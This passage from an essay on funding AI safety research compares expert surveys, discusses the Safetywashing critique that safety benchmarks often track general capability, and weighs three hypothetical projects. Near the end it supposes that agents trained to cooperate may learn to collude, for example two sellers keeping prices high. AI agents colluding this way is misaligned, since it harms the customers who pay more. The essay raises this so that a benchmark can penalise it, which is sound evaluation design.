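The survey also can't settle whether ML for patching or for advising leaders deserves more money, because neither was on the list. The organisers concentrated on technical work in or close to the model and deliberately left out social factors. The listed area closest to advising leaders is human–AI collaboration, which includes how AI may change people's decisions but also covers much else.

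The respondents thought that protecting weights and controlling access were very important but hard to advance with $10 million. Hendrycks and Woodside gave cyberdefence their top score for tractability, but they were rating uses of ML, whereas protecting weights and controlling access are large engineering jobs. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a separate ranking with a similar pattern, in which many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out and tend to need governments or large institutions. The most cost-effective priorities are more modest, such as shared resources and procedures for responding to incidents.

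MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a larger survey, in which more than 270 experts gave their judgements over several rounds. They assessed risks for 2025 to 2030 rather than research areas, so a funder can't use their answers to work out which project would reduce a risk most cheaply. According to MIT Sloan, the experts also observed that the people and organisations most vulnerable to AI risks are often not the best placed to address them. This supports spending on defences for those who can't afford their own.

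### When better AI passes for safer AI

Under a broad definition of safety, ordinary progress in AI can pass for safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 for general ability and 45, 65 and 85 on a supposed safety test. The safety test adds no new information, because each result is the general ability score plus five. A fourth model that scored 60 for general ability and 80 on the safety test would be more interesting, because its general ability would predict a safety score of only 65.

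*Safetywashing* proposes limiting AI safety research to goals whose progress can be measured separately from general AI progress. Tests of how well models find software flaws and forecast events would probably not easily meet this standard, because much of the recent improvement in both came from better general models. But a patch protects a server equally well whether it came from a safety project or a better general model.

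Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would therefore include a project that the definition in *Safetywashing* might exclude. The stricter definition is more useful for judging claims of progress. A higher score for finding flaws shows that a model has become more capable, but to show that people are safer, a company would have to count the patches people installed or, better, the attacks that failed.

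Hendrycks and Mazeika designed their questionnaire to catch such cases. They ask researchers how their project improves safety more than general capabilities, and whether it advances tasks that ordinary AI research already covers. Their warning signs include general prediction, reasoning and giving models access to the internet. A forecasting system that searches the web has all three, even though they recommended this strand of research themselves.

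In AI, forecasting skill turned out to overlap heavily with general capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside had expected less overlap, partly because forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related in people. But they called the area tentative and thought others should discourage the work if it began to advance general capabilities. Many forecasting projects, however, build on general models without improving them, so they benefit from general progress more than they cause it.

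### Three projects put to the test

For any proposal, a funder can ask which route to harm from AI the project would make less likely, who else would pay for it, and what else it would make possible. The answers often suggest ways to improve the project.

Suppose a team wants to build a tool that patches the open-source programs, such as Triton, that companies use to run AI models. Stealing or hijacking a model is a direct route to harm, and the tool would make both harder if companies installed the patches. But NVIDIA and the AI companies have good reason to pay for much of this work themselves. The team could add more by covering the small, volunteer-run libraries these programs depend on and by paying experts to check the patches.

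A tool that proves each flaw with an exploit would also help attackers. The team could instead accept flaw reports from others and release only patches and tests, though attackers could still learn from the patches. This version of the project would be a good use of safety money, and it would count as AI safety because it protects AI models from misuse.

Another team proposes a forecasting assistant that estimates the chances of wars, epidemics and financial crises for ministers. It might prevent a leader's misjudgement, but many of those crises have little to do with AI. Companies already sell forecasts and compete on accuracy, so the team could probably get funding elsewhere. A government planning an attack could also use the assistant to choose a moment when other countries were unlikely to respond.

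The assistant may be worth having, but the case for funding it as AI safety is weak. The case would be stronger if the team also tested how often former ministers noticed the assistant's mistakes. Relying too much on AI can cause harm, and a company that sells forecasts has little reason to publicise how often its customers follow bad ones.

The last team wants to build a benchmark for how well agents from different companies cooperate when they have to share appointments, computing time or a market. The benchmark would address harm from several models acting together, which tests of a single model can miss. Companies that sell teams of agents will pay to find out whether a team serves its own customer, but they have much less reason to measure harm to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders support facilities for testing groups of agents within two years, for less than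 $10 million.

Developers could train their agents on the benchmark, and agents that learn to cooperate may also learn to collude. The team should therefore include effects on outsiders in the score, so that two sellers who collude to keep prices high lose points for the extra their customers pay. It should also publish how much of each score can be predicted from an agent's general ability.

With those changes, the benchmark would have the strongest case of the three for being called AI safety, and it would probably be the least likely to get funding elsewhere. But its scores would protect people only if someone acted on them. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy scheduling agents that do badly when they share a clinic with another company's agents.
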